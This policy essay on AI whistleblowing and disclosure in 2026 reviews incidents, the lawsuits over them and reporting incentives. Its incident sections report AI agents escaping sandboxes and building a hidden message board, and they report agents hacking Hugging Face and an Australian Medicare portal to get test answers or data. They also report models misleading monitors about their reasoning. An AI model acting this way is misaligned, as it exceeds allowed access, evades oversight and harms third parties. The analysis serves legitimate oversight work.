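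OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI made broader promises when they signed the EU's code of practice. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who learns of systemic risks through work for the company and reports them to the competent authorities on reasonable grounds. This promise isn't limited to employees or to reports of violations. Signatories also promise to inform workers of the company's whistleblower policy every year. These promises would cover many people whom SB 53 leaves out, but an American contractor might struggle to enforce them.

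### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A law against retaliation only helps if someone can prove why the employer acted. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation discourages everyone still at the company from raising concerns.

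That autumn OpenAI dismissed three more safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. By October 2, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had described reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

A week later, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say exactly what the researchers had done.

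The researchers disagreed in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep it possible to monitor AI systems, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

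Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, gave more details in a letter to OpenAI on October 29. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

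The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Someone discussing safety concerns and someone leaking trade secrets would have equally good reason to use disappearing messages. A company also has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets from outsiders, including well-meaning ones.

SB 53 might not have protected the researchers even if their account is entirely correct. METR and Redwood Research are neither public authorities nor managers at OpenAI, so under the law's wording, information that an employee gives them isn't a protected report. Yet organisations like these are the most likely to understand a technical warning. An employee who doubts that the Attorney General would understand a test result has no clear protection for asking an outside expert first.

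The lawmakers' letter also describes an earlier case in which employees did speak up. Citing *The New York Times*, it says two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face hack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The warning came early enough to matter, but the employees gave it only to people who had a reason to keep going. OpenAI didn't mention it when answering an earlier letter from Casar on August 31.

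### Resigning in public

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

The post went viral. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators embedded access to the company's systems. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Lau and colleagues place the resignation at the start of this debate, but they also describe several incidents that month in which AI models broke into or probed outside systems, so Amodei might have published the essay without Coxon's post.

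Coxon's post criticised how the labs were behaving and didn't expose a particular hidden capability. An employee who resigns this way can show the public that an insider is alarmed without revealing confidential information, and so takes less legal risk than a leaker. But a regulator can't do much with that alone, because to check whether a lab was hiding something, it would need to know which model to ask about and which test results to request. A former employee who made those details public would be in roughly the position that the Right to Warn signatories complained about two years earlier.

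## How hidden AI incidents and models came to light in 2026

In 2026, the public learned that AI models had broken into several organisations during tests, and that labs had discovered capabilities they were not ready to announce. No named employee is known to have revealed any of the main cases. The table shows how each case became public.

| Case | When it happened | When the lab knew | When the public knew | Who brought it out |
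|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | In use inside Anthropic from February 24 | By February 24 | March 26 | Journalists, from files Anthropic left exposed |
| Anthropic models hack three organisations | May | Late July | About July 31 | Anthropic |
| Meta model hacks a company | May | Late July | About August 7 | Meta |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | May | Late July | September 18 | *The Wall Street Journal*, then Google |
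| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 24 | Australia's prime minister, after OpenAI told an agency |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | About July 10 to 13 | July 19 to 20 | July 16 (the attack), July 21 (OpenAI's part) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Unclear | Unclear | September 25 | OpenAI and the research lab Transluce |
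| Weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Unclear | Unclear | About December 1, without details | US officials and the labs |

### An attack that the victim announced first

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure earlier that week. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack but named no culprit, because the company didn't know who was responsible. The company had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills.

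The most capable of these models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The public learned that it existed and was capable of hacking only because it had broken into another company's servers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later gave a much longer history. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, but let them install software from an internal server. On May 12, an agent left a note on that server asking other agents for a file. The agents then used the server as a message board, and on May 26 one of them got the server to send requests to the internet for it.

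An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. On July 4, heavy use by the agents crashed the server. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. The leaders handling the problem didn't know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI resumed testing, and by July 8 the agents had a new board. Two days later, one of them found publicly exposed login credentials for Hugging Face accounts. The agents used these and several previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face in search of answers to the test.

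This makes it hard to say when OpenAI knew. One team had seen part of the problem eight weeks before the public heard of it, but the people who could have stopped the tests hadn't understood it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. On this evidence, OpenAI mostly failed to notice the problem rather than hiding it. But the leaders of a large lab can easily end up honestly denying that they knew something some of their staff had seen.

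Accounts also differ on whether OpenAI discovered its role by itself. California says in its lawsuit that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19 and its investigation found the connection to Hugging Face the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) suggests how both could be partly right. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials in its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised it was the same incident.

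OpenAI commissioned an outside review from METR and Redwood Research but asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week covers the attack but not the warnings in May or OpenAI's discovery of its own role. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's account of the warnings and the discovery.

### Four labs with the same problem

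Irregular is a start-up that tests models' hacking abilities for several labs. In May, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real organisations during its tests. OpenAI said a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test systems connected to the internet while the models had been told they were in a simulation.

In Google's case, Gemini's task was to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one company's system, and found credentials for two other companies in a public repository. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini stopped when it identified the companies as real.

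Irregular says it notified the labs in late July. Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations, and Meta disclosed a similar case about a week later. Google said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* asked, and confirmed the story on September 18. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, counts seven weeks from the first disclosure to Google's, so the first came around the end of July.

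This is the year's best natural comparison because the labs received similar news from the same firm, Irregular, at about the same time. Anthropic and Meta told the public within weeks. Google took seven weeks and disclosed the hacks only after a reporter asked, having decided that it didn't have to make them public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

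Google told the companies that Gemini had hacked, which had the strongest interest in knowing, but withheld the incident from the public. Whether that counts as concealment depends on how strong the public's interest was. Anyone comparing the labs' safety records that August would have known about Anthropic's and Meta's break-ins but not Google's, and could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The *Journal*'s source could have been someone at Google, Irregular or one of the hacked companies, so an insider may have played a part that the table doesn't show.

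### Three months before Australia found out

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then hacked into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

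Much of what is known about the delay comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released on November 23 at a senator's request. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of billions of earlier test and training runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on September 10, at an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

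Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public after a phone call with Sam Altman. He said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. It conceded it should have shared its early findings sooner, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports.

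That is a plausible reason for a delay, but Australia heard it only afterwards. The email came four weeks after the internal record, almost twice the 15 days that SB 53 allows for reporting a critical safety incident to California. However, that rule may not cover a breach that did no known harm.

The Australian government also kept the breach from the public for several days. The released messages show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready.

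On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its review had found agents using several US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, in unexpected ways. It said the agents had accessed only public information. The same day, Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes both announcements.

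Outsiders can sometimes discover an incident by themselves, as Transluce did and as others did with Volkswagen's emissions. But Transluce could do so only because the agents had acted on the open internet.

### Not noticing and not telling

The total delay is the time before the lab knew plus the time it then took to tell the public. The table gives ranges for the incidents in Irregular's tests because some dates are approximate.

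| Case | Before the lab knew | From then until the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | None | At least 30 days |
| Anthropic, Irregular tests | 7 to 13 weeks | Under 2 weeks |
| Meta, Irregular test | 7 to 13 weeks | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Google, Irregular tests | 7 to 13 weeks | 7 to 8 weeks |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 43 days |
| Hugging Face | About 9 days | 2 days |

In most of the incidents, the lab took longer to notice the problem than to disclose it afterward. Even a perfectly enforced duty to report would have shortened only the delay in disclosure. For example, an employee couldn't have reported the Medicare breach in July if nobody at OpenAI had yet found it in the logs.

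OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack two days after its own alarm, when the victim had already announced the attack and gone to law enforcement. In the Medicare case, where the victim had noticed nothing, OpenAI took 29 days to tell the agency and left the public announcement to the prime minister. The Hugging Face attack was much more serious, which could explain part of the difference. But a lab also has less to gain from staying silent once a victim is looking for the attacker.

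### When only the government knows

Governments were the first outsiders to learn about the year's two main capability secrets. Anthropic had briefed US officials about Mythos Preview before its draft announcement leaked, and it publicly announced what the model could do 12 days after the leak.

The labs' discoveries in cryptography followed a similar pattern. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a newer kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency told The Record that there were also unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use. These unpublished discoveries led US officials that week to urge organisations to replace their existing cryptography faster, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

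OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about these weaknesses. In a joint statement on December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce the pause in research that the National Security Agency had reportedly requested.

The labs told the authorities about the problem and had good reason to withhold the details from the public. But the public has to trust the labs and officials about how severe it is. A bank, for example, can't easily decide how urgently to replace its encryption without knowing what is wrong with it.

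Secrecy also protects people only until someone else makes the same discovery. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who favours careful disclosure, argued in December that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

### What anonymous insiders added

Journalists' sources indicated that there might be many more incidents than the public record showed. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating cases in which models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Mills's sources said the models had escaped sandboxes, hijacked websites, created message boards and tried to get around monitoring.

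The "tens of thousands" of incidents include failed attempts as well as successful ones, and tests in which researchers deliberately tried to make a model misbehave, so the number alone doesn't show a vast cover-up. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the labs.

A low rate of misbehaviour can also produce a large total. Anthropic had reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 percent of tests where it couldn't complete the task otherwise. If that rate applied to all tests, 10,000 attempts would take about 670,000 runs, and Mills's sources said labs perform hundreds of thousands of runs or more. The rate in ordinary tests is probably lower, but it is still hard to judge the danger from the total alone.

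Two months later, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Her sources said some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

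An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even if doing so hurt its own interests. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases. In their replies, neither company disputed that it had much stronger models than it had released.

The September report named types of behaviour and gave a rough number, so an investigator could ask a lab for its records of sandbox escapes. The November report drew on more than two dozen sources, so it is hard to dismiss as one unhappy employee's opinion. But it gave a regulator less to check, because it didn't identify a particular test in which a model had deceived its monitors, or give the result.

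Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September also served more as a general warning than as a disclosure. The best example of a specific warning is an internal one that two OpenAI employees reportedly gave executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. Insiders in 2026 therefore seem to have shared specifics mostly in private. They may have feared dismissal or a lawsuit, or reasonably wanted to avoid publishing instructions for an attack. Journalists may also have left out details that would have identified their sources.

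### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The most specific count of incidents came from a state investigation. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI had recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

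The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by "refusing to provide detailed information about the full universe of incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control and constant oversight while removing safeguards and missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped.

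OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, citing its technical report, the independent review and its notices to affected organisations. The spokesperson said the lawsuit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab had found, and that the company would continue to share information with the attorney general (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

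No court has ruled on these allegations. If the state is right about the subpoenas, this would be the clearest case of concealment in 2026, because OpenAI would have knowingly withheld information from an authority with a legal right to it. OpenAI could still have legitimate objections to the request, for example if the full records would reveal unpatched flaws in other companies' software. Even then, it would normally have to persuade a court to narrow the request.

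The state's figure of 80 doesn't necessarily conflict with Mills's tens of thousands. Hers covers several organisations' investigations and includes failed attempts, while the state's covers one company's losses of control during testing. A lab that can decide what counts as a loss of control can also influence how alarming its total looks, which is one reason a regulator would want the underlying records as well as the number.

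The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial amount for OpenAI, but a court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants court orders to change the company's behaviour, which could matter more than the penalties. The public first learned of the 80 incidents from the lawsuit, rather than from a whistleblower or company announcement.

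### The European Commission's questions

By mid-October, the European Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they tested and contained their models, according to a Euronews report that The Next Web described. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are a much stronger threat than California's penalty of $2,500 per violation. However, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the testing of prototypes like the one that attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI never planned to sell. If they are right, the Commission might have little power over such models.

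Both companies had publicly disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Another lab might conclude that disclosing incidents attracts investigators, which would be worrying. But OpenAI's incidents were serious enough to attract attention however they came out, and Google's silence ended when a newspaper ran a story.

### Whether one disclosure led to another

The public Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to carry out a wider review of its old records, and that is how it discovered the Medicare breach. The same review found its agents' activity on US government websites.

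The evidence that one lab's disclosure prompted another's is weaker. Anthropic's announcement came about ten days after OpenAI's admission, and Meta's about a week after that. But Irregular had notified the labs in late July, so they may all have been responding to the same notice. Irregular may have checked its tests because of Hugging Face, though the timing alone doesn't show this.

The labs were also a little like cartel members, in that each had reason to think others shared its problem, and any of them could draw attention to Irregular by talking. By August, The Next Web had linked the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents to the firm, which gave reporters an obvious reason to ask about its other customers. Google still waited for a reporter to ask. Without a reward for going first or a penalty for going last, the pressure from other labs' disclosures was not enough to make it come forward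 unprompted.

### The cases nobody can count

The delays in these cases are far shorter than the years that discovered cartels typically stay hidden, but this doesn't show that labs are worse at keeping secrets, because a secret that began in 2026 and came out by early December can have lasted 11 months at most. Longer secrets, such as a dangerous result that a lab hid in June and keeps quiet until 2028, can't be in the table yet.

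The cases that came out are also mostly incidents, which, unlike unused capabilities, can leave evidence outside the lab. The table includes only two capabilities. One became known because Anthropic misconfigured a data store, and the other because labs took their findings to the government. A lab that wanted to hide something would try to avoid both.

OpenAI's figure of 80 losses of control includes only those the company noticed and chose to count, so the true total is unknown. OpenAI took almost two months and reviewed billions of runs to find the Medicare breach, and the same logs may still contain other undiscovered incidents.

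## Rules that could raise the rate of reporting

Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, but neither is known to have told a regulator. For someone in that position, going outside the company makes sense only if what the report might achieve outweighs what it might cost:

p × R + a × G > d × L

R is the reward for reporting, and p is the chance of receiving it. G is the most money the employee would give up to make sure somebody deals with the danger, and a is the chance that the report achieves this. L is what the employee would lose if the lab retaliated, and d is the chance that it does. A new rule can lead more employees to report only if it changes one of these quantities or what employees believe about them.

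### The sums for a lab employee

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported data that put the median Anthropic engineer's total pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Whistleblowers in Dey and colleagues' study took about a year to find a new job, and later earned about 8 percent less than comparable colleagues. A year without pay and ten years at 8 percent less would cost the engineer about $1 million. Adding the nearly $2 million in shares that Kokotajlo risked makes L about $3 million. Companies in Dey and colleagues' study fired about a third of the employees who complained. If d is one third, the expected loss is about $1 million.

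SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million and offers no reward. If it paid an employee 10 to 30 percent of the largest penalty, as the SEC would, the reward would be $100,000 to $300,000. This is far less than the shares alone, and less than the expected loss even if the penalty were certain. The EU can fine a lab 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, but it doesn't pay rewards either. The table shows how likely a penalty would have to be for the reward alone to cover the expected loss.

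| Penalty | Reward of 10 to 30% | Chance of a penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53's maximum) | $100,000 to $300,000 | Never enough |
| $15 million (3% of $500 million turnover) | $1.5 million to $4.5 million | 67% to 22% |
| $150 million (3% of $5 billion turnover) | $15 million to $45 million | 7% to 2% |

Few tips lead to a reward like the one in the last row. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. At odds of about 1 in 530, a $45 million reward has an expected value of about $85,000. An engineer with internal test results would have much better odds than the average tipster, but might not know how much better.

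Money is often not a whistleblower's main motive. Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowers and found that at least 26 had moral motives and 8 had financial ones. But only four had used a process that could have paid them, and the sample consists of famous cases in which the whistleblower got someone to listen.

Suppose an engineer would give up as much as $500,000 to have a danger dealt with. Without a reward, this engineer would keep quiet even if certain that the report would work, because the expected loss from reporting is $1 million.

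### Protecting reports of danger

Legal protection can make retaliation less likely and reduce what an employee loses from it, since a court can order the employer to pay back some of the lost money. It does neither if the law doesn't cover the report, which is why many proposals cover dangers that break no law. Earlier laws against retaliation seem to have done more to improve workplace safety than to expose fraud.

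Small differences in wording could decide whether such a law works. Grassley's bill protects employees who report a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the quoted phrase. They argue that an employee might otherwise have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, while the company could cite any cosmetic step as its response.

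Another option is to protect employees who report that a lab broke its own safety policy. LawAI warned California's expert panel against protecting only these reports, because labs would then have a reason to adopt weak policies. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recommends adding this protection to the federal bill, which already covers reports of dangers. This seems safer because employees could report dangers under the bill's protection even if their lab had no safety policy, although labs would still have some reason to keep their policies vague.

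Outside testers need protection too. Many work for one of the lab's partner organisations, so they are neither employees nor contractors of the lab. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone, including organisations, to whom a lab has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. As a warning, they cite the early history of Sarbanes-Oxley, when the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company. Congress later amended the law to cover subsidiaries.

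Gitau and colleagues also propose treating any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise, as California already does. Their proposal would let foreign employees whose visas were at risk stay and work for up to two years at a time while their complaint was pending. A company that retaliated could be fined up to 1 percent of its worldwide revenue, which would be $50 million for a lab with revenue of $5 billion. California can impose a fine of $10,000.

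### A duty to disclose, with a name on it

Even when a whistleblower is well protected, the agency that receives the report may be unable to act on it. A law requiring labs to disclose dangerous capabilities would give the agency a rule to enforce, making reports more likely to lead to action. It would also make penalties possible, and therefore rewards for whistleblowers.

Breaking the reporting duty has to carry a serious penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews one frontier developer's proposals for regulation and argues that liability for severe harm is what would give the other obligations consequences. The developer had stated this liability only as a general principle.

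*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a much stronger rule, requiring a lab to get a regulator's approval before training a very large model and again before deploying it. It lists several main difficulties, including that a lab might use a model internally without permission, and it recommends better whistleblower protection. Even a strict licensing system would therefore depend partly on insiders to report violations.

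Requiring named officers to certify a lab's reporting could make the duty to report harder to evade. Sarbanes-Oxley requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their company's accounts personally. A lab's head of safety could certify every quarter that the lab had told the regulator about every test result above a set danger threshold, including results from models it uses only internally. An engineer who knew of a missing result could then report a false certificate without proving that the model was dangerous. This would help the many lab employees who doubt their ability to judge how serious a risk is.

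But an officer who is liable for what they know may prefer not to find out. The leaders who dealt with OpenAI's crashed server didn't know about the agents' message board, and could truthfully have signed a certificate that left it out. So the certificate should also list the tests the lab ran and the people the officer asked, and the heads of the testing teams should sign their own parts. The regulator would have to set the thresholds and a minimum list of tests, or labs could comply by testing less.

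### Silencing contracts and shares

Grassley's bill would stop a lab from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who has made a protected report. Gitau and colleagues point out that this helps only employees who know their rights and are willing to risk a dispute, while others read the contract and keep quiet. Gitau and colleagues recommend copying SEC Rule 21F-17, which makes it illegal to impede a report to the Commission, whether or not the contract stopped anyone from reporting. Under such a rule, an AI regulator could punish a lab for the wording of its exit agreements before any employee had come forward.

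Protecting shares would matter even more. If the law fully protected the engineer's $2 million in shares, the loss from dismissal would fall from $3 million to $1 million, and the expected loss from $1 million to about $330,000. The engineer who values a solution at $500,000 would then report if the chance of success was above 67 percent. A reward from a $1 million penalty could not make as much difference.

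American law is unclear on whether employees can recover damages for shares they have not yet fully earned. Courts have sometimes awarded such damages but have also called them speculative, and a recent case held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues want the bill's remedy of double back pay to include equity explicitly.

A lab could still get around this, for example by leaving a former employee out of the next share sale, since employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company allows it. The law would have to guarantee whistleblowers the same chance to sell as everyone else, but it can't protect them from a fall in the share price if the report damages the company.

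### Rewards, and who would pay

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the penalty, perhaps more than the 10 to 30 percent that the SEC pays, because lab employees give up lucrative careers. The reward has to be smaller than the penalty so that a lab and an employee can't profit by staging a violation.

The Senate has passed a similar scheme for a related problem, the smuggling of AI chips. Under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, people whose information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of it, paid from a fund made up of violators' fines, according to the Office of Senator Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. The think tank IAPS expects the programme to pay for itself, according to its briefing *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*. This is plausible for smuggling, because it is clearly illegal and regulators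 can fine the smugglers.

A government could instead pay employees a fixed sum for reporting a serious danger that their lab hadn't disclosed, even if the lab had no legal duty to disclose it. The government's own experts would first have to confirm the danger, and a levy on large labs would fund the payments. No country seems to have tried this for AI. The government would have to decide which dangers counted as serious, and employees would have a reason to exaggerate.

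Rewards might also weaken moral motives, as they did among Afghan employees in Fiorin's study when a report could hurt a colleague. Beri and Baker consider the experimental evidence on this mixed, and think the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks. They also worry that labs could cite a very generous programme as a reason to resist audits.

### Leniency for labs, testers and officers

Leniency could help when several labs share a problem, as they did after Irregular's tests. If every lab had faced a large fine for staying silent and the first to report had escaped it, Google would have had a reason to report quickly.

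A leniency rule for AI labs should probably differ from Harrington's rule for cartels, which gives immunity only to the first firm to report. An AI regulator would mainly want information, and each lab has different facts about its own models. If only the first lab to report received immunity, the others would have no further reason to report, so the regulator could offer them smaller penalty reductions for reporting within, say, two weeks.

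A testing firm is in an even better position to report, since one message from Irregular could have exposed all the incidents. But a firm that informs on its customers may lose them, and immunity wouldn't make up for the lost business. A better rule would require testing firms to notify the regulator whenever they notify a lab. If it covered every testing firm, labs would have no reason to prefer a more discreet competitor.

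Certification could create the same race to confess inside a single lab that cartel members face. If two officers have signed a false certificate, both face a real penalty, and the first to admit it goes free, each must worry that the other will confess first.

Leniency can also give managers a deadline for reporting after an employee complains. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide by the law firm Debevoise, describes a programme that the US Department of Justice announced in 2024. A company that reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint can normally expect to avoid prosecution if it meets the other conditions, even if the employee has already gone to the Department.

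For a lab, 120 days is too long, because it might not need to keep the capability secret even that long. California's 15-day deadline for reporting safety incidents would be a better model. The employee also needs to keep their claim to a reward if the company reports first. Otherwise, they would do better to skip the internal complaint.

### A channel that understands the report

An anonymous channel lowers the chance of retaliation, and expert staff raise the chance that somebody acts on a report. If anonymity halved the engineer's risk of dismissal, and the shares were already safe, the expected loss would fall to about $170,000. The engineer would then report if the chance of success exceeded 33 percent.

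Insiders appear to want anonymity. Koch's group, AIWI, identified sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. It also followed six AI whistleblowers who had given their names. One of them won a legal case but cannot find work.

A reporting channel needs enough staff to handle its tips. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC's team of 30 to 50 people is too small for the tens of thousands of tips it handles a year, which is at least 500 per person. An AI office would get fewer tips, but each could require someone who knows how to test a model. Such people are expensive to hire because labs pay engineers over half a million dollars.

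An employee may also want advice before deciding to report. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. Beri and Baker suggest that a government office could include a similar body to help people work out whether they have reasonable cause to report. Labs' staff would also have to know about it. According to The Cognitive Revolution, most insiders Koch's group surveyed did not know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy.

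It is hard for employees to report anonymously when their employer controls the computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers how countries could check each other's compliance, proposes that employees visit the inspectors in person at a secure building. Every employee would go for the same length of time, so a visit would not identify a whistleblower. This would be impractical for a company with 100,000 staff, but perhaps not for a lab's research and testing teams. Even there, the visits couldn't hide the source of a fact that only three people knew.

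### Escrow

An information escrow holds a person's report in confidence and releases it only if somebody else files a matching one. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, designed it mainly for reports of sexual harassment at universities, where nobody wants to be the first to accuse a professor. They suggested that it could also help whistleblowers.

Escrow changes several parts of the inequality. A second report makes the first more credible, so someone is more likely to act. Retaliation is harder when the company has several people to blame. A matching report also reassures an employee who was unsure whether what they saw was serious. Depositors don't know whether anyone has reported before them, so a later report is unlikely to copy an earlier one.

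Ayres and Unkovic simulated professors who harass between one and four students. Without escrow, each victim had a 10 percent chance of making a direct complaint. With escrow, 5 percent of those who would have complained directly and 15 percent of those who would have stayed silent used it instead. The chance that a university would investigate a harasser rose from 27.3 to 31.2 percent.

That is a modest gain, and about 74 percent of deposits never found a match. When the simulation required three matching reports instead of two, 97 percent went unmatched and investigations became less likely. Escrow also slightly reduced investigations when most victims would have complained anyway. With a 70 percent chance of a direct complaint, the investigation rate fell from 94.6 to 93.8 percent, because some people who would have complained directly used escrow instead.

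A lab secret could have many more witnesses than a harasser has victims. If 20 people at a lab knew about a concealed test result and each had a 1 percent chance of reporting it directly, the chance that at least one would do so is 18 percent. If a tenth of the others would use an escrow, the chance that the secret gets out through either route rises to 68 percent. With three witnesses, escrow raises the chance from 3 to 6 percent. These figures assume that people decide independently, but they suggest that escrow could offset the bystander effect in a large group and do little in a small one.

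Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, has run an escrow since January 2025 where technology and government employees can deposit their concerns. Depositors choose their employer and the subject of their concern from menus, and lawyers look for matches, according to TIME. If two matched depositors both consent, Psst puts them in touch. A lawyer holds a key that can decrypt the deposits, so someone could sue Psst to try to get the key.

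Researchers at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab have built tools to reduce the need for trust. *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* describes a prototype that encrypts each report, splits it into fragments and stores them on independent servers. The servers release the fragments only when enough matching reports have arrived. Another tool checks, without asking for a name, that the person filing a report works for the company. It gives them a coded message that looks like a grocery list to send from their work email, and the mail system's digital signature shows where the message came from.

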